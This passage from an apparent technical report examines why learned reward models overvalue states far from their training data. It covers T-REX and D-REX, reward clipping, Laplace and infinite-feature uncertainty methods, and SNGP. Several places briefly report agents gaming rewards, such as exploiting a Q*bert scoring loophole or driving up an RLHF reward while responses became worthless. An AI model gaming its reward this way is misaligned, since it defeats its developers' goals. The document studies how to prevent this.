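| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
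| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

The researchers also compared the learned rewards' predictions with true scores for play much better than any demonstration. The predictions were accurate for five of the eight games but less so for Pong, Q*bert and Hero. In Pong, the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. In Q*bert, the agent did well despite the reward's poor extrapolation, because it found a repeatable way of scoring that no demonstration contained.

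The Atari results are weaker evidence about extreme feature values than they may seem, because the network's inputs were pixels between 0 and 1. Better play led to new images but not to larger inputs. The simulated runners are closer to the speed example, since their task was to move forward as fast as possible. Using ReLU reward networks, T-REX clearly outran its demonstrations on HalfCheetah and on a one-legged hopper. On a four-legged runner, the predicted and true scores were less strongly correlated, and the agent did worse than its best demonstration in one of the two settings.

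A follow-up method, D-REX, does not need anyone to rank the demonstrations. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), an agent learns to copy the demonstrations. The researchers then replace a growing share of its actions with random ones and assume that more randomness means worse performance. This gives them a ranking, and the rest of the method is the same as T-REX.

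The paper also proves a sufficient condition for outperforming the demonstrator. Write the learned reward as a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The agent is guaranteed to do better than the demonstrations if

J(best) − J(demonstrations) > ε_features + 2·ε_max / (1 − γ).

J is the expected total of true rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, and "best" is the best possible policy. ε_max is the largest error of the learned reward in any state. ε_features is the largest difference between the best policy and the agent in any one feature's discounted total. The condition therefore requires a demonstrator with enough room for improvement and a learned reward that is accurate in every state.

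Suppose the best policy earns 10, the demonstrations earn 6, γ is 0.99 and ε_features is zero. The guarantee then applies only if the gap of 4 exceeds 200·ε_max, so the learned reward must be off by less than 0.02 in every state. An error of 1 in even a single state would require a gap of more than 200. If speed has no limit and the learned terminal slope differs from the true one, ε_max is infinite and the guarantee never applies. The agent may still succeed, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and errors in states it never visits do no harm.

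D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. The gain was 77% for the hopper and 418% for HalfCheetah. It averaged 39% across the Atari games, excluding Q*bert, where the agent exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. The Atari results ranged from a 226% gain in Beam Rider to a large loss in Pong, where the score fell from 14 to −9.5. All these figures are from the best of three training runs for each task, so a typical run would probably gain less.

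### Clipping and squashing the reward

Clipping and squashing both keep a learned reward from growing without limit. Clipping replaces any reward above a ceiling with the ceiling, and squashing passes the reward through a function that levels off, such as the logistic function σ. If the learned reward ranks a worse outcome above a better one, neither method can reverse that order.

In the speed example, clipping the reward at 5 has no effect up to a speed of 26, where the reward reaches 5. All higher speeds get the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer 100 to 26, but it still prefers 26 to 10. Squashing the reward relative to a speed of 6, with σ(r(v) − r(6)), gives 0.60 at a speed of 10 and 0.9999 at 100. The squashed reward always increases with speed, but the gain beyond 100 is tiny.

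Limiting the reward does make penalties more effective. With a penalty of 0.01 per unit of speed, the original reward still has no maximum, because at high speeds it rises by 0.1 per unit. With the same penalty, the clipped reward peaks at a speed of 26 and the squashed reward at about 27. The agent therefore stops speeding up much sooner, but still at more than twice the highest speed that raters saw.

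Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested such limits by training a language model, Gemma2-2B, with PPO on different transformations of a learned reward. Another language model then compared the trained model's responses with those from before this training, adjusting for length. A win rate of 50% means no change.

| Transformation of the reward | Win rate |
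|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clipping to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Subtracting the running mean and dividing by the standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Rescaling between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| σ(reward − reward of a reference response) | 70.8% |

Without a transformation, the reward kept rising while the responses became almost worthless. Clipping failed just as badly, probably because its limits depended on a running mean, so the ceiling would have risen with the language model's scores. In a separate test with fixed ceilings, lower ceilings reduced the damage.

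The last method did best. Its output is the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater would prefer the new response to the reference response. The method never changes which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher, so it can't have helped by correcting the reward model's ordering. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to steadier training. PPO uses a second network, called the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make that prediction harder. Consistent with this, the method helped less with GRPO, which has no critic.

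A bounded reward can still mislead an agent. T-REX passed its Atari rewards through a sigmoid before training agents on them, yet it scored 0 in Hero. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rubric scores to train a language model to answer medical questions. These scores measure the share of a checklist that an answer satisfies, so they can't exceed 100%. The training score kept rising to 72%, while the trusted score on a different set of medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600. The reward in this experiment came from checklists, not a learned reward function.

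Other methods are designed to keep the agent near the data or to lower the scores of unfamiliar states, which can change the ordering. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) restricts the agent to actions that the dataset supports. *Learning Value Functions from Undirected State-only Experience* (2022) describes a network that outputs 1 minus the length of a feature vector, so its output can't exceed 1. A state scores highly only if its features are close to zero, which is less likely for an unfamiliar state. Neither approach can distinguish good unfamiliar states from bad ones, so both may also prevent the kind of improvement that T-REX achieved.

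To discourage the agent from leaving the training data, Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the states used for reward training from those the agent visited, then reduced the learned reward by a penalty based on the classifier's output. The agent performed even worse. They attribute this to the classifier giving the agent another learned function to exploit, but expect that a better-designed penalty could work.

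## Gaussian uncertainty over the weights of a ReLU network

Training normally produces one value for each weight, although slightly different values would fit the data almost as well. Networks with these different values make similar predictions near the training data, but small differences in their slopes produce large differences in output far from it. Averaging their predictions therefore lowers confidence there.

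Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a Gaussian distribution over the weights keeps a two-class ReLU network's confidence below 100% far from the training data. A Gaussian over only the last layer's weights is enough. But the confidence can still approach a limit well above 50%, and the network's average output is as extreme as it was without the Gaussian.

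### The corrected logit

The last layer of a two-class network multiplies the features φ(x) by weights w to get a single logit, a = w·φ(x). Suppose that w follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The logit is then Gaussian too, with mean m and variance s²:

m = μ·φ(x) and s² = φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x).

The prediction is the average of σ(a) over this distribution. No exact formula exists for that average, but a standard approximation takes three steps:

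1. Replace σ(a) with Φ(λa), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z is below t. Setting λ² = π/8 gives the two curves the same slope at zero.
2. Φ(λa) is the probability that Z − λa is negative. When a is random as well, Z − λa is Gaussian with mean −λm and variance 1 + λ²s², so the average is exactly Φ(λm/√(1 + λ²s²)).
3. Turn Φ back into σ with the same replacement.

The result is

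p ≈ σ(z), with z = m / √(1 + (π/8)·s²).

The denominator is always positive, so z has the same sign as m and equals zero only where m does. The correction therefore does not move the boundary between the two classes or reduce accuracy. Kristiadi and colleagues contrast this with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions over networks with randomly disabled units and can move the boundary.

### Why confidence settles below 1

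Along a ray, the features eventually enter a last linear region, where φ(βx) = βu + c for some fixed vectors u and c. The mean of the logit then grows like β(μ·u), and its standard deviation grows like β√(uᵀΣu). The constants stop mattering, β cancels, and

z → (μ·u) / √((π/8)·uᵀΣu).

Without the Gaussian, the denominator would stay at 1 and z would grow without bound. If the features stop growing along the ray, u is zero and this formula doesn't apply, but the logit also stops growing.

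The proof for a Gaussian over all the layers is similar. It treats the output as a linear function of small changes in the weights, and the standard deviation again grows in proportion to β. Neither proof requires the Gaussian to come from Bayesian statistics. In a test on toy data, a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction also kept confidence below 1 far from the data, but its predictions near the data lacked structure.

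Far enough from the training data, almost every possible set of weights gives near-certainty for one class or the other, depending on the sign of its slope. The average prediction therefore tends to the probability that the slope is positive.

### The speed example with uncertain weights

In the speed example, the learned reward is 0.5·max(0, v) − 0.4·max(0, v − 6), so its last-layer weights are 0.5 and −0.4. Suppose each weight has an independent Gaussian error with variance 0.01. Increasing the speed from 10 to v raises both features by d = v − 10, so the reward difference has mean 0.1d and variance 0.02d².

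| Speed v | Mean reward difference from 10 | Standard deviation | Preference over 10, fixed weights | Preference over 10, uncertain weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 4 | 5.7 | 0.98 | 0.748 |
| 100 | 9 | 12.7 | 0.9999 | 0.754 |
| 1,000 | 99 | 140 | almost 1 | 0.756 |

At v = 100, for example, z = 9/√(1 + (π/8)·162) = 1.12, and σ(1.12) = 0.754. The limit is about 0.756 rather than 0.5 because the terminal slope, which has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.14, has a 76% chance of being positive.

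The theorem itself guarantees much less than this. For a last-layer Gaussian, it shows that the limiting confidence is at most

σ(‖μ‖ / √((π/8)·λ_min)),

where λ_min is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. Here ‖μ‖ is 0.64 and λ_min is 0.01, so the bound is 0.99996. A guarantee of "below 1" can therefore be consistent with near-certainty.

### The Laplace approximation and the prior variance

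The variance of 0.01 was an arbitrary choice. A Laplace approximation calculates the variances from the training loss, without retraining the network. Training ends near a minimum of the loss, where the loss is roughly a parabola in each direction. The variance should be small in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the data determine the weights well there, and large where the loss is nearly flat, because many values fit about equally well.

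Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, summed over the training examples. A second ingredient is the prior, a Gaussian with variance σ₀² that describes which weights were plausible before training. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, corresponds to such a prior. The covariance is

Σ = (H + I/σ₀²)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, the variance is σ₀²/(1 + σ₀²h). When the data provide no information, h is 0 and the variance equals σ₀². When they provide a lot, it is close to 1/h.

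Suppose 100 raters compare a speed of 10 with a speed of 9, and the only unknown is the slope between them. Each comparison adds p(1 − p) to the curvature h. For p = 0.525, this is about 0.249 per comparison, so h is about 24.9. If we keep the fitted slope at 0.1, the result depends on the prior variance.

| Prior variance | Variance of the slope | Limiting preference for very high speeds over 10 |
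|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.039 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.86 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | almost 1 |

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence never increases as the prior variance grows, and that it approaches the original network's confidence as the prior variance shrinks to zero. A very large prior variance also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, so they choose a value that gives high probabilities to the correct labels of held-out images and uncertain predictions on images of uniform noise.

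### Tests on scaled noise

The first tests used two-class versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, each with the two classes hardest to tell apart. The researchers multiplied 2,000 images of uniform noise by 100 and measured average confidence, which would ideally be 50%. It was between 98.8% and 100% for the ordinary networks, and temperature scaling barely changed it. With a last-layer Laplace approximation, it was 67.5% on MNIST and between 50.6% and 53.5% on the other three.

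The networks also became less confident about ordinary test images. Average confidence fell from 99.9% to 79.4% on the MNIST pair and from 94.5% to 66.7% on the CIFAR-100 pair. The scaled noise was still easy to distinguish from ordinary images, since a test image received higher confidence than a noise image at least 93.6% of the time.

The theorems cover only two classes, but the experiments also included the full datasets, with noise multiplied by 2,000. They compared the last-layer method with two Gaussians over the weights of all the layers. The "diagonal" Gaussian treats every weight's error as independent, while the "Kronecker" Gaussian includes correlations within each layer. The table gives average confidence on the scaled noise.

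| Trained on | Normal training | Last layer | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 84.9% | 55.6% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 60.7% | 61.8% | 10% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 60.8% | 62.4% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 41.5% | 37.1% | 1% |

The last-layer method was the best on three datasets but had almost no effect on MNIST. The paper's main text still describes all the Bayesian methods as performing well on far-away inputs. Its appendix suggests that the variances on MNIST may have been too small. This fits the formula, which allows a limit close to 1 when the variance is small. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers had chosen the prior variance using the same kind of noise at normal brightness.

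The gains were smaller on more realistic unfamiliar images. With the last-layer method, the CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence fell from 62.5% to 45.9% on images of house numbers and from 97.1% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10 test images. The chance that a CIFAR-10 test image received higher confidence than a house number rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

The last-layer method takes little computation. Calculating its covariance for the CIFAR-10 network took 23 seconds. Predicting the whole test set then took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network, 100 for the diagonal method and 151 for the Kronecker method.

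### What a last-layer Gaussian leaves out

A last-layer Gaussian represents uncertainty about how much each feature counts, but not about the features themselves. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, lists this as one of the method's two main limitations. The other is that a Gaussian has a single peak, so it can't represent several quite different sets of weights that all fit the data.

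In the speed example, the features bend only at 0 and 6. No choice of last-layer weights makes the reward turn downward at a speed of 30, so the Gaussian assigns that possibility zero probability. More data can increase the overconfidence. With a prior variance of 1, increasing the number of comparisons between speeds of 10 and 9 from 100 to 10,000 raises the limiting preference for very high speeds from 0.69 to 0.9997. Those comparisons determine the slope just below 10 very well but contain no information about speeds above 10.

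It is unclear how much the omission matters in general. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) compares last-layer approximations with whole-network ones and finds no setting in which the last-layer version fits worse. However, its theory describes randomly initialized networks, and its assumptions don't extend to networks trained on realistic data.

The result can also depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged. If we do this to both features in the speed example and keep the variance of the outgoing weights at 0.01, the limiting preference falls from 0.756 to 0.528, because errors in the outgoing weights now have ten times the effect. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) examines a related problem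 with a common method of choosing the prior from the training data. The chosen prior depends on which of these equivalent networks training produces.

### Uncertainty that stops rising

A limit below 1 on the network's confidence is not enough to distinguish distant inputs from those near the training data. Ulmer and Cinà's theorem shows that common measures of uncertainty approach fixed values as one feature grows, and it also covers methods that draw several networks from an approximate distribution over the weights.

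The condition that V has no zero entries in the last region must hold for every network, but the networks can enter different regions and have different matrices. As the feature grows, each network's softmax probabilities stop changing, so their average and any variance or entropy calculated from them also stop changing.

Suppose a five-member ensemble classifies inputs into two classes, and far from the training data four members favour class A and one favours class B. As the input moves further away, each member's confidence in its favoured class tends to 1, so the average probability of A tends to 0.8. Mutual information is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. The members' entropies tend to zero, so mutual information tends to the entropy of a four-to-one split, about 0.72 bits. If all five members favour A, mutual information tends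 to zero and the ensemble appears to have no epistemic uncertainty. In both cases, moving the input ten times further away barely changes the mutual information.

In their half-moons tests, Ulmer and Cinà used 500 training points to compare a single network (with and without temperature scaling), Monte Carlo dropout, an ordinary ensemble and an "anchored" ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ. All showed some open-ended regions of nearly constant uncertainty. With dropout, mutual information was lowest around the training data, as it should be, but a tube-shaped region of low uncertainty continued far beyond the data. An ordinary ensemble reduced this effect, and the anchored ensemble almost eliminated it. The researchers also tried a method that learns a Gaussian over all the weights during training, but left it out because they found no suitable settings despite an extensive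 search.

The plots also showed narrow bands, along the boundaries between classes, where uncertainty kept changing. These bands are consistent with the theorem, which describes an input moving parallel to one axis. Such a path eventually leaves any band not parallel to that axis. The theorem doesn't cover features with a limited set of values, such as blood type, because they can't go to infinity.

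Ulmer and Cinà show that confidence settles, and they list the work of Kristiadi and colleagues among possible remedies. The two results are compatible, because Kristiadi and colleagues show that a Gaussian over the weights can lower the level at which confidence settles. Whether that level is low enough to flag an input depends on the confidence of ordinary predictions. In the speed example with uncertain weights, the probability of preferring 100 over 10 is 0.754. The probability of preferring 10 over 4.4 is 0.751, although both speeds are familiar, so the probability alone can't distinguish the two comparisons.

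The variance of the reward difference can distinguish the two comparisons. It is 162 for the first and 0.47 for the second, and it keeps growing as speed increases. The theorem covers only measures calculated from probabilities, so it does not rule out using the variance of the logit or reward directly. Applying this to a learned reward is an inference, since neither paper tested one.

Using regression outputs instead of probabilities doesn't always solve the problem. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) tested ensembles of networks that predict a material's properties from the positions of its atoms. Under extreme extrapolation, the ensembles' uncertainty often levelled off or even fell. Some of the networks used tanh units, whose outputs also level off, but the paper concludes that this doesn't fully explain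 the result.

### Adding infinitely many ReLU features

Confidence falls to that of a uniform guess only if the variance grows faster than the square of the distance. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) achieve this in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* by adding a random function with infinitely many kinks to the network's output. The function has mean zero, so it increases the output's variance without changing its mean.

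With one input, start with K ReLU features whose kinks c₁ to c_K are evenly spaced between 0 and some large value C. Give each an independent random weight with mean zero and variance τ²C/K. At a point x between 0 and C, only the features with kinks below x are active, and the variance of their sum is

(τ²C/K) · Σ (x − c_i)².

As K grows, this sum becomes an integral:

τ² · ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = τ²x³/3.

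With a finite number of features, the variance grows only as x² beyond the last kink, because no new features switch on there. If there are infinitely many, new ones keep switching on as x moves outward, and the variance grows as x³. In the speed example, the reward can then bend at any speed, including speeds above 10.

The random function is a Gaussian process. Its kernel gives the covariance between the function's values at any two points, and the variance formula is the special case where the two points are the same. A mirrored set of features covers negative x, so the variance is zero at the origin and grows in both directions. For several inputs, the method averages the one-dimensional kernels rather than multiplying them, because a product would be zero whenever any input was zero. With N inputs, a single input at x therefore adds at least τ²x³/(3N) to the variance. One extreme input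 is enough to raise the variance, although its effect is smaller when there are many inputs.

Far from the training data, the mean logit grows like β and its standard deviation like β^1.5, so the corrected logit shrinks like 1/√β. The paper proves that, for a network with K classes, every class probability tends to 1/K as the whole input is scaled up. The same algebra applies when only one feature grows, though the theorem isn't stated for that case. The probabilities approach 1/K slowly, because the distance must quadruple to halve the corrected logit.

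### Why the data must lie near the origin

Adding a Gaussian process would normally require updating it on all the training data, which takes a lot of computation. The method avoids this by assuming that the data lie close to the origin, where the kernel is negligible. If every input's length is at most δ, with δ below 1, the kernel between any two inputs is at most of order δ³. The training data then carry almost no information about the added function, so the researchers can add its variance to that of an already trained network. Developers can usually meet the condition by centring and rescaling the inputs.

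The added variance therefore depends on distance from the centre of the data, not from the nearest training example. If the data form a ring, the middle gets no added variance even though it contains no training examples. An input in a gap between two clusters may have the same problem.

ReLU-based methods can already be overconfident in such gaps. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) fitted one-dimensional data in separate clusters. An ensemble and a method based on random ReLU networks both became confident between the clusters, where their predictions were wrong. The random ReLU networks were nearly straight there, so what they learned in one cluster strongly affected their predictions far from it. On eight real datasets, random functions that could vary over shorter distances were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the ensemble's uncertainty matched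 the size of its errors best.

Kristiadi and colleagues also apply the same kernel to the network's hidden layers to improve uncertainty estimates closer to the data. This helps because an unfamiliar image can have ordinary pixel values but produce unusual activations in a hidden layer.

### Results of the infinite-feature extension

The researchers added the extension to three methods and again multiplied uniform noise by 2,000. SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training, and deep kernel learning uses a Gaussian process as the last layer. The table gives average confidence, which would ideally be 10%.

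| Base method | CIFAR-10: before | CIFAR-10: after | SVHN: before | SVHN: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kronecker Laplace | 64.5% | 29.9% | 63.4% | 27.5% |
| SWAG | 63.5% | 29.3% | 50.2% | 27.5% |
| Deep kernel learning | 46.4% | 22.0% | 49.1% | 22.1% |

Confidence fell a lot but did not reach 10%. The small number of samples probably explains much of the gap. The researchers averaged ten random draws for each prediction, and when the variance is enormous, each draw puts nearly all the probability on a random class. With ten draws and ten classes, the class picked most often gets 27.5% on average, which matches two of the SVHN results.

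A separate experiment scaled up ordinary test images, using the last-layer Laplace approximation as the base method. Without the extension, confidence on MNIST again stayed far above 10%. With the extension, confidence fell to the level of a uniform prediction on all four datasets at fairly small scaling factors, and confidence on the original images barely changed.

For unfamiliar images at normal brightness, the researchers set a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones passed. They tuned the extension partly on artificial noise images. Averaged over five unfamiliar datasets, the extension reduced the share that passed from 24.8% to 3.6% for the MNIST classifier and from 29.8% to 24.2% for the CIFAR-10 one. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, the share fell from 69.5% to 63.0%, but only because fewer noise images and pictures of clothing passed. The share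 of CIFAR-10 photographs that passed rose slightly, from 77.9% to 79.1%.

This tuning made the stated probabilities on familiar images less accurate. The calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 2.8% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.7% to 15.8% on CIFAR-100. The extension has only one adjustable scale per layer, so it can't give unfamiliar images a high variance without also raising it for nearby familiar ones. Tuning on familiar images alone mostly avoided the rise in calibration error but gave smaller gains.

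### When the mean reward stays extreme

Tests on four regression datasets are closer to the learned-reward setting. The researchers drew random inputs, multiplied them by 2,000 and measured the standard deviation of each prediction.

| Dataset | Familiar inputs: before / after | Scaled inputs: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.405 / 0.407 | 823 / 2,504 |
| Concrete | 0.324 / 0.329 | 581 / 3,394 |
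| Energy | 0.252 / 0.253 | 320 / 2,139 |
| Wine | 0.126 / 0.129 | 24 / 1,949 |

The extension made the error bars much wider for distant inputs and left them almost unchanged for familiar ones. By design, it did not change the mean predictions, which matters more for rewards than for classifiers. A classifier combines the mean and variance of its logits into a probability, so a large variance can cancel out an extreme mean. An agent trained on the mean reward does not use the variance. In the speed example, it still gains 9 points by going from 10 to 100, however wide the error bars are.

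The variance can help only if the training process uses it. Developers could stop training when it becomes large, ask raters about the situations that caused it, or change the agent's reward. The speed example shows how the last option depends on the variance's growth rate.

If developers subtract k standard deviations from the mean reward difference, a Gaussian over the two weights gives 0.1d − 0.141kd. This falls with speed if k is above 0.71 and rises without limit if k is below that. If they also add a cubic term, 0.001d³, to the variance of the reward difference, any positive k makes the result negative at high enough speeds, but for k = 0.1 those speeds are above about 990.

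Developers could instead train the agent on the probability that a rater prefers its speed to 10. With uncertain weights alone, this probability always rises with speed, so the agent still has a reason to go faster. With the added cubic variance, it peaks at 0.68 near a speed of 27, then falls to 0.62 at 100 and 0.54 at 1,000. The agent would stop speeding up near 27, which is still almost three times the highest speed that raters saw.

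The probability never falls below 0.5, because the correction can't change the sign of the mean difference. If raters would find a speed of 100 dangerous, the model would still predict a slight preference for it over 10.

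## Spectral normalization with a distance-aware output layer

Far from the training data, the Gaussian methods still give extreme mean outputs, and the infinite-feature extension measures distance only from the centre of that data. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP). Its output layer bases uncertainty on a new input's distance from the training examples, and its mean output stays bounded however far the input moves. SNGP also limits how much the hidden layers can distort distances before the output layer measures them.

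*A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory and experiments. SNGP recognized unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary network on all the main benchmarks. The theory explains only part of this, because most of the networks tested do not meet its conditions.

### The argument for a uniform prediction

Training data provide no evidence about the labels in places where there are no examples. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the prediction with the smallest loss in the worst case. One loss they use is the Brier score,

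Σ (p_k − t_k)² = Σ p_k² − 2p_y + 1,

where t_k is 1 for the correct class y and 0 for the others. The worst case occurs when the correct class is the one with the smallest predicted probability. With K classes, that probability is at most 1/K and the sum of squares is at least 1/K, so the worst-case score is at least 1 − 1/K. Only the uniform prediction reaches this minimum.

With ten classes, a uniform prediction always scores 0.90. A prediction with 99% confidence scores almost 0 if it is right and 1.98 if it is wrong. The confident prediction therefore has a lower average score if it is right more than about 55% of the time, but its worst-case score is more than twice as high.

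Liu and colleagues prove that the uniform prediction is also best for a wider family of losses, including the usual logarithmic one. Over all inputs, the best worst-case prediction is a mixture like the one Meinke and Hein used in 2019. It weights the network's prediction by P_in, the probability that the input belongs to the training domain, and the uniform prediction by 1 − P_in.

The argument assumes that the labels outside the domain are as unfavourable as possible and that all misclassifications are equally serious. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption always holds. A classifier trained on trucks may receive a picture of a pickup truck, for which "truck" is a sensible answer and a uniform prediction wastes information. The proof also takes P_in as given and does not show how to calculate it.

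### Distance awareness

Liu and colleagues propose estimating P_in from the distance between an input and the training data. They describe distance awareness as a necessary condition for good uncertainty estimates, but the theorem shows only that the best prediction depends on P_in. Their claim also assumes that P_in depends on distance.

Their definition uses the average distance to the training examples, so it can make the model more certain in a hole in the data than on the data. If the examples form a ring of radius 1, for example, the average distance is 1 from the empty centre but about 1.27 from a point on the ring.

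The model they hold up as the standard doesn't have this problem. It is a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, which has the same form as the terms of an RBF network:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2).

The kernel is 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. Only nearby training examples reduce the variance, so it is high at the centre of a large enough ring of training data.

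### Feature collapse

A Gaussian process applied directly to pixels tends to generalize poorly, because pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar the contents of two images are. SNGP therefore applies it to the features h(x) from a network's last hidden layer. This works only if the hidden layers keep unfamiliar inputs away from familiar ones. Feature collapse occurs when they map clearly different inputs to nearly the same features.

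If two inputs x and x′ have the same features, h(x) = h(x′), any output layer gives them the same prediction and the same uncertainty estimate. In the speed example, the hidden features are max(0, v) and max(0, v − 6). Both are zero when the robot moves backward (v < 0), so the output layer cannot distinguish v = −1 from v = −1,000.

Ordinary training can encourage collapse because, as Kang and colleagues found, layers come to respond mainly to a few directions. Differences in other directions can shrink without raising the loss, even though they may be the ones that would identify an unfamiliar input.

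### How much ten residual blocks can distort a distance

Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input instead of replacing it:

h(x) = x + g(x).

Suppose that g changes by at most α times the distance between any two inputs, with α below 1. If x and x′ are a distance d apart, their corrections differ by at most αd. In the worst case this difference directly opposes or reinforces the difference between x and x′, so the outputs are between (1 − α)d and (1 + α)d apart. Each further block can multiply the distance by another factor in this range. After L blocks,

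(1 − α)^L · d ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + α)^L · d.

The lower limit depends on the "x +" in each block. Without it, a layer with small weights could still map every input to the same point.

| α | Smallest factor after ten blocks | Largest factor after ten blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,024 |

At α = 0.5, the bound rules out complete collapse, and the hidden distance must grow without limit as an input moves away. But the bound allows one input to be 59,000 times as far from a training example as another and still have the same hidden distance. It therefore gives almost no guarantee that the network ranks inputs correctly by distance.

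It also requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input. Image classifiers usually reduce the number of dimensions, so they must lose some information. Liu and colleagues consider strict preservation neither possible nor desirable in practice, since a very small α makes each block nearly copy its input and limits what the network can learn.

Even a network that preserved distances perfectly would preserve only distances between raw inputs. Moving an object in a photograph can change thousands of pixels without changing what the object is, while adding the word "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. Liu and colleagues argue that a bound on raw distances still gives a looser bound on differences in meaning. Its looseness depends on how much the two kinds of distance differ for each pair of inputs.

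### Computing the spectral norm

If g consists of a weight matrix W followed by ReLU units, α is at most the spectral norm of W, which is its largest singular value and the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. Spectral normalization keeps this norm below a chosen bound c.

SNGP estimates the spectral norm by power iteration, because calculating all the singular values at every training step would be slow. Power iteration starts with a random vector v, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, and rescales the result to length 1. Repeating the multiplications and rescaling turns v toward the direction that W stretches most, and the length of Wv approaches the spectral norm.

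For example, let W multiply the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, so its spectral norm is 3. If v starts with two equal coordinates, the estimate is 2.24 at first, then rises to 2.98 after one iteration and 2.9998 after two. If the estimate λ exceeds c, training replaces W with cW/λ. With c = 0.95, the new matrix multiplies the coordinates by about 0.95 and 0.32. Liu and colleagues found that one iteration per training step is enough, because the weights change only slightly between steps and implementations normally reuse the previous vector.

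The researchers set the bound c to 0.95 for a text classifier, 6 for image classifiers and 10 for a classifier of bacterial DNA. The image networks needed a large value to stay accurate, partly because the method measures the norm of convolutional layers imprecisely and batch normalization rescales their outputs afterwards. A bound of 6 doesn't ensure that α is below 1, so the guarantee against collapse no longer applies. The researchers normalized only one dense layer in the text classifier, and the DNA classifier had no residual blocks.

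### The output layer in four steps

An exact Gaussian process with N training examples requires inverting an N × N matrix, which takes time that grows as N³. SNGP replaces the exact Gaussian process with a layer that can be trained like any other.

1. **Random cosine features.** The layer computes D features from h, each equal to √(2/D)·σ·cos(w·h + b). The weights w come from a standard normal distribution and b is uniform between 0 and 2π. Both stay fixed after the initial draw. The constant σ sets the overall scale, and D was 1,024 in most experiments.
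2. **Trained output weights.** The logit is Φ·β, where Φ is the list of features. Ordinary gradient descent trains β together with the hidden layers, with a penalty on large values of β.
3. **Posterior covariance.** During the last pass through the data, the method adds up the matrix Σ⁻¹ = τI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ΦᵢΦᵢᵀ over the training examples, where pᵢ is the predicted probability for example i and τ is the strength of the penalty. Inverting this matrix gives the covariance of β, as in the Laplace approximation.
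4. **Corrected logit.** For a new input, the variance is s² = ΦᵀΣΦ, and the method divides the logit by √(1 + (π/8)s²), as Kristiadi and colleagues do.

The cosines reproduce the RBF kernel on average. The product of two matching features contains

2·cos(w·h + b)·cos(w·h′ + b) = cos(w·(h − h′)) + cos(w·(h + h′) + 2b).

Averaging over b removes the last term, and averaging the remaining term over w gives exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). Inputs with similar features therefore have similar cosines, and inputs whose features are far apart have almost unrelated cosines.

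The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.25 for a training example with a predicted probability of 0.5, but about 0.01 for one with a predicted probability of 0.99. Examples that the network classifies with near-certainty therefore reduce the variance around them about 25 times less than ambiguous ones do.

### The mean far from the training data

Suppose a single training example at h = 0 fixes the logit there at 2. For an exact Gaussian process with prior mean 0 and prior variance 1, the predictions change with distance as follows.

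| Distance from the example | Mean logit | Variance | Confidence after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.9999 | 0.505 |

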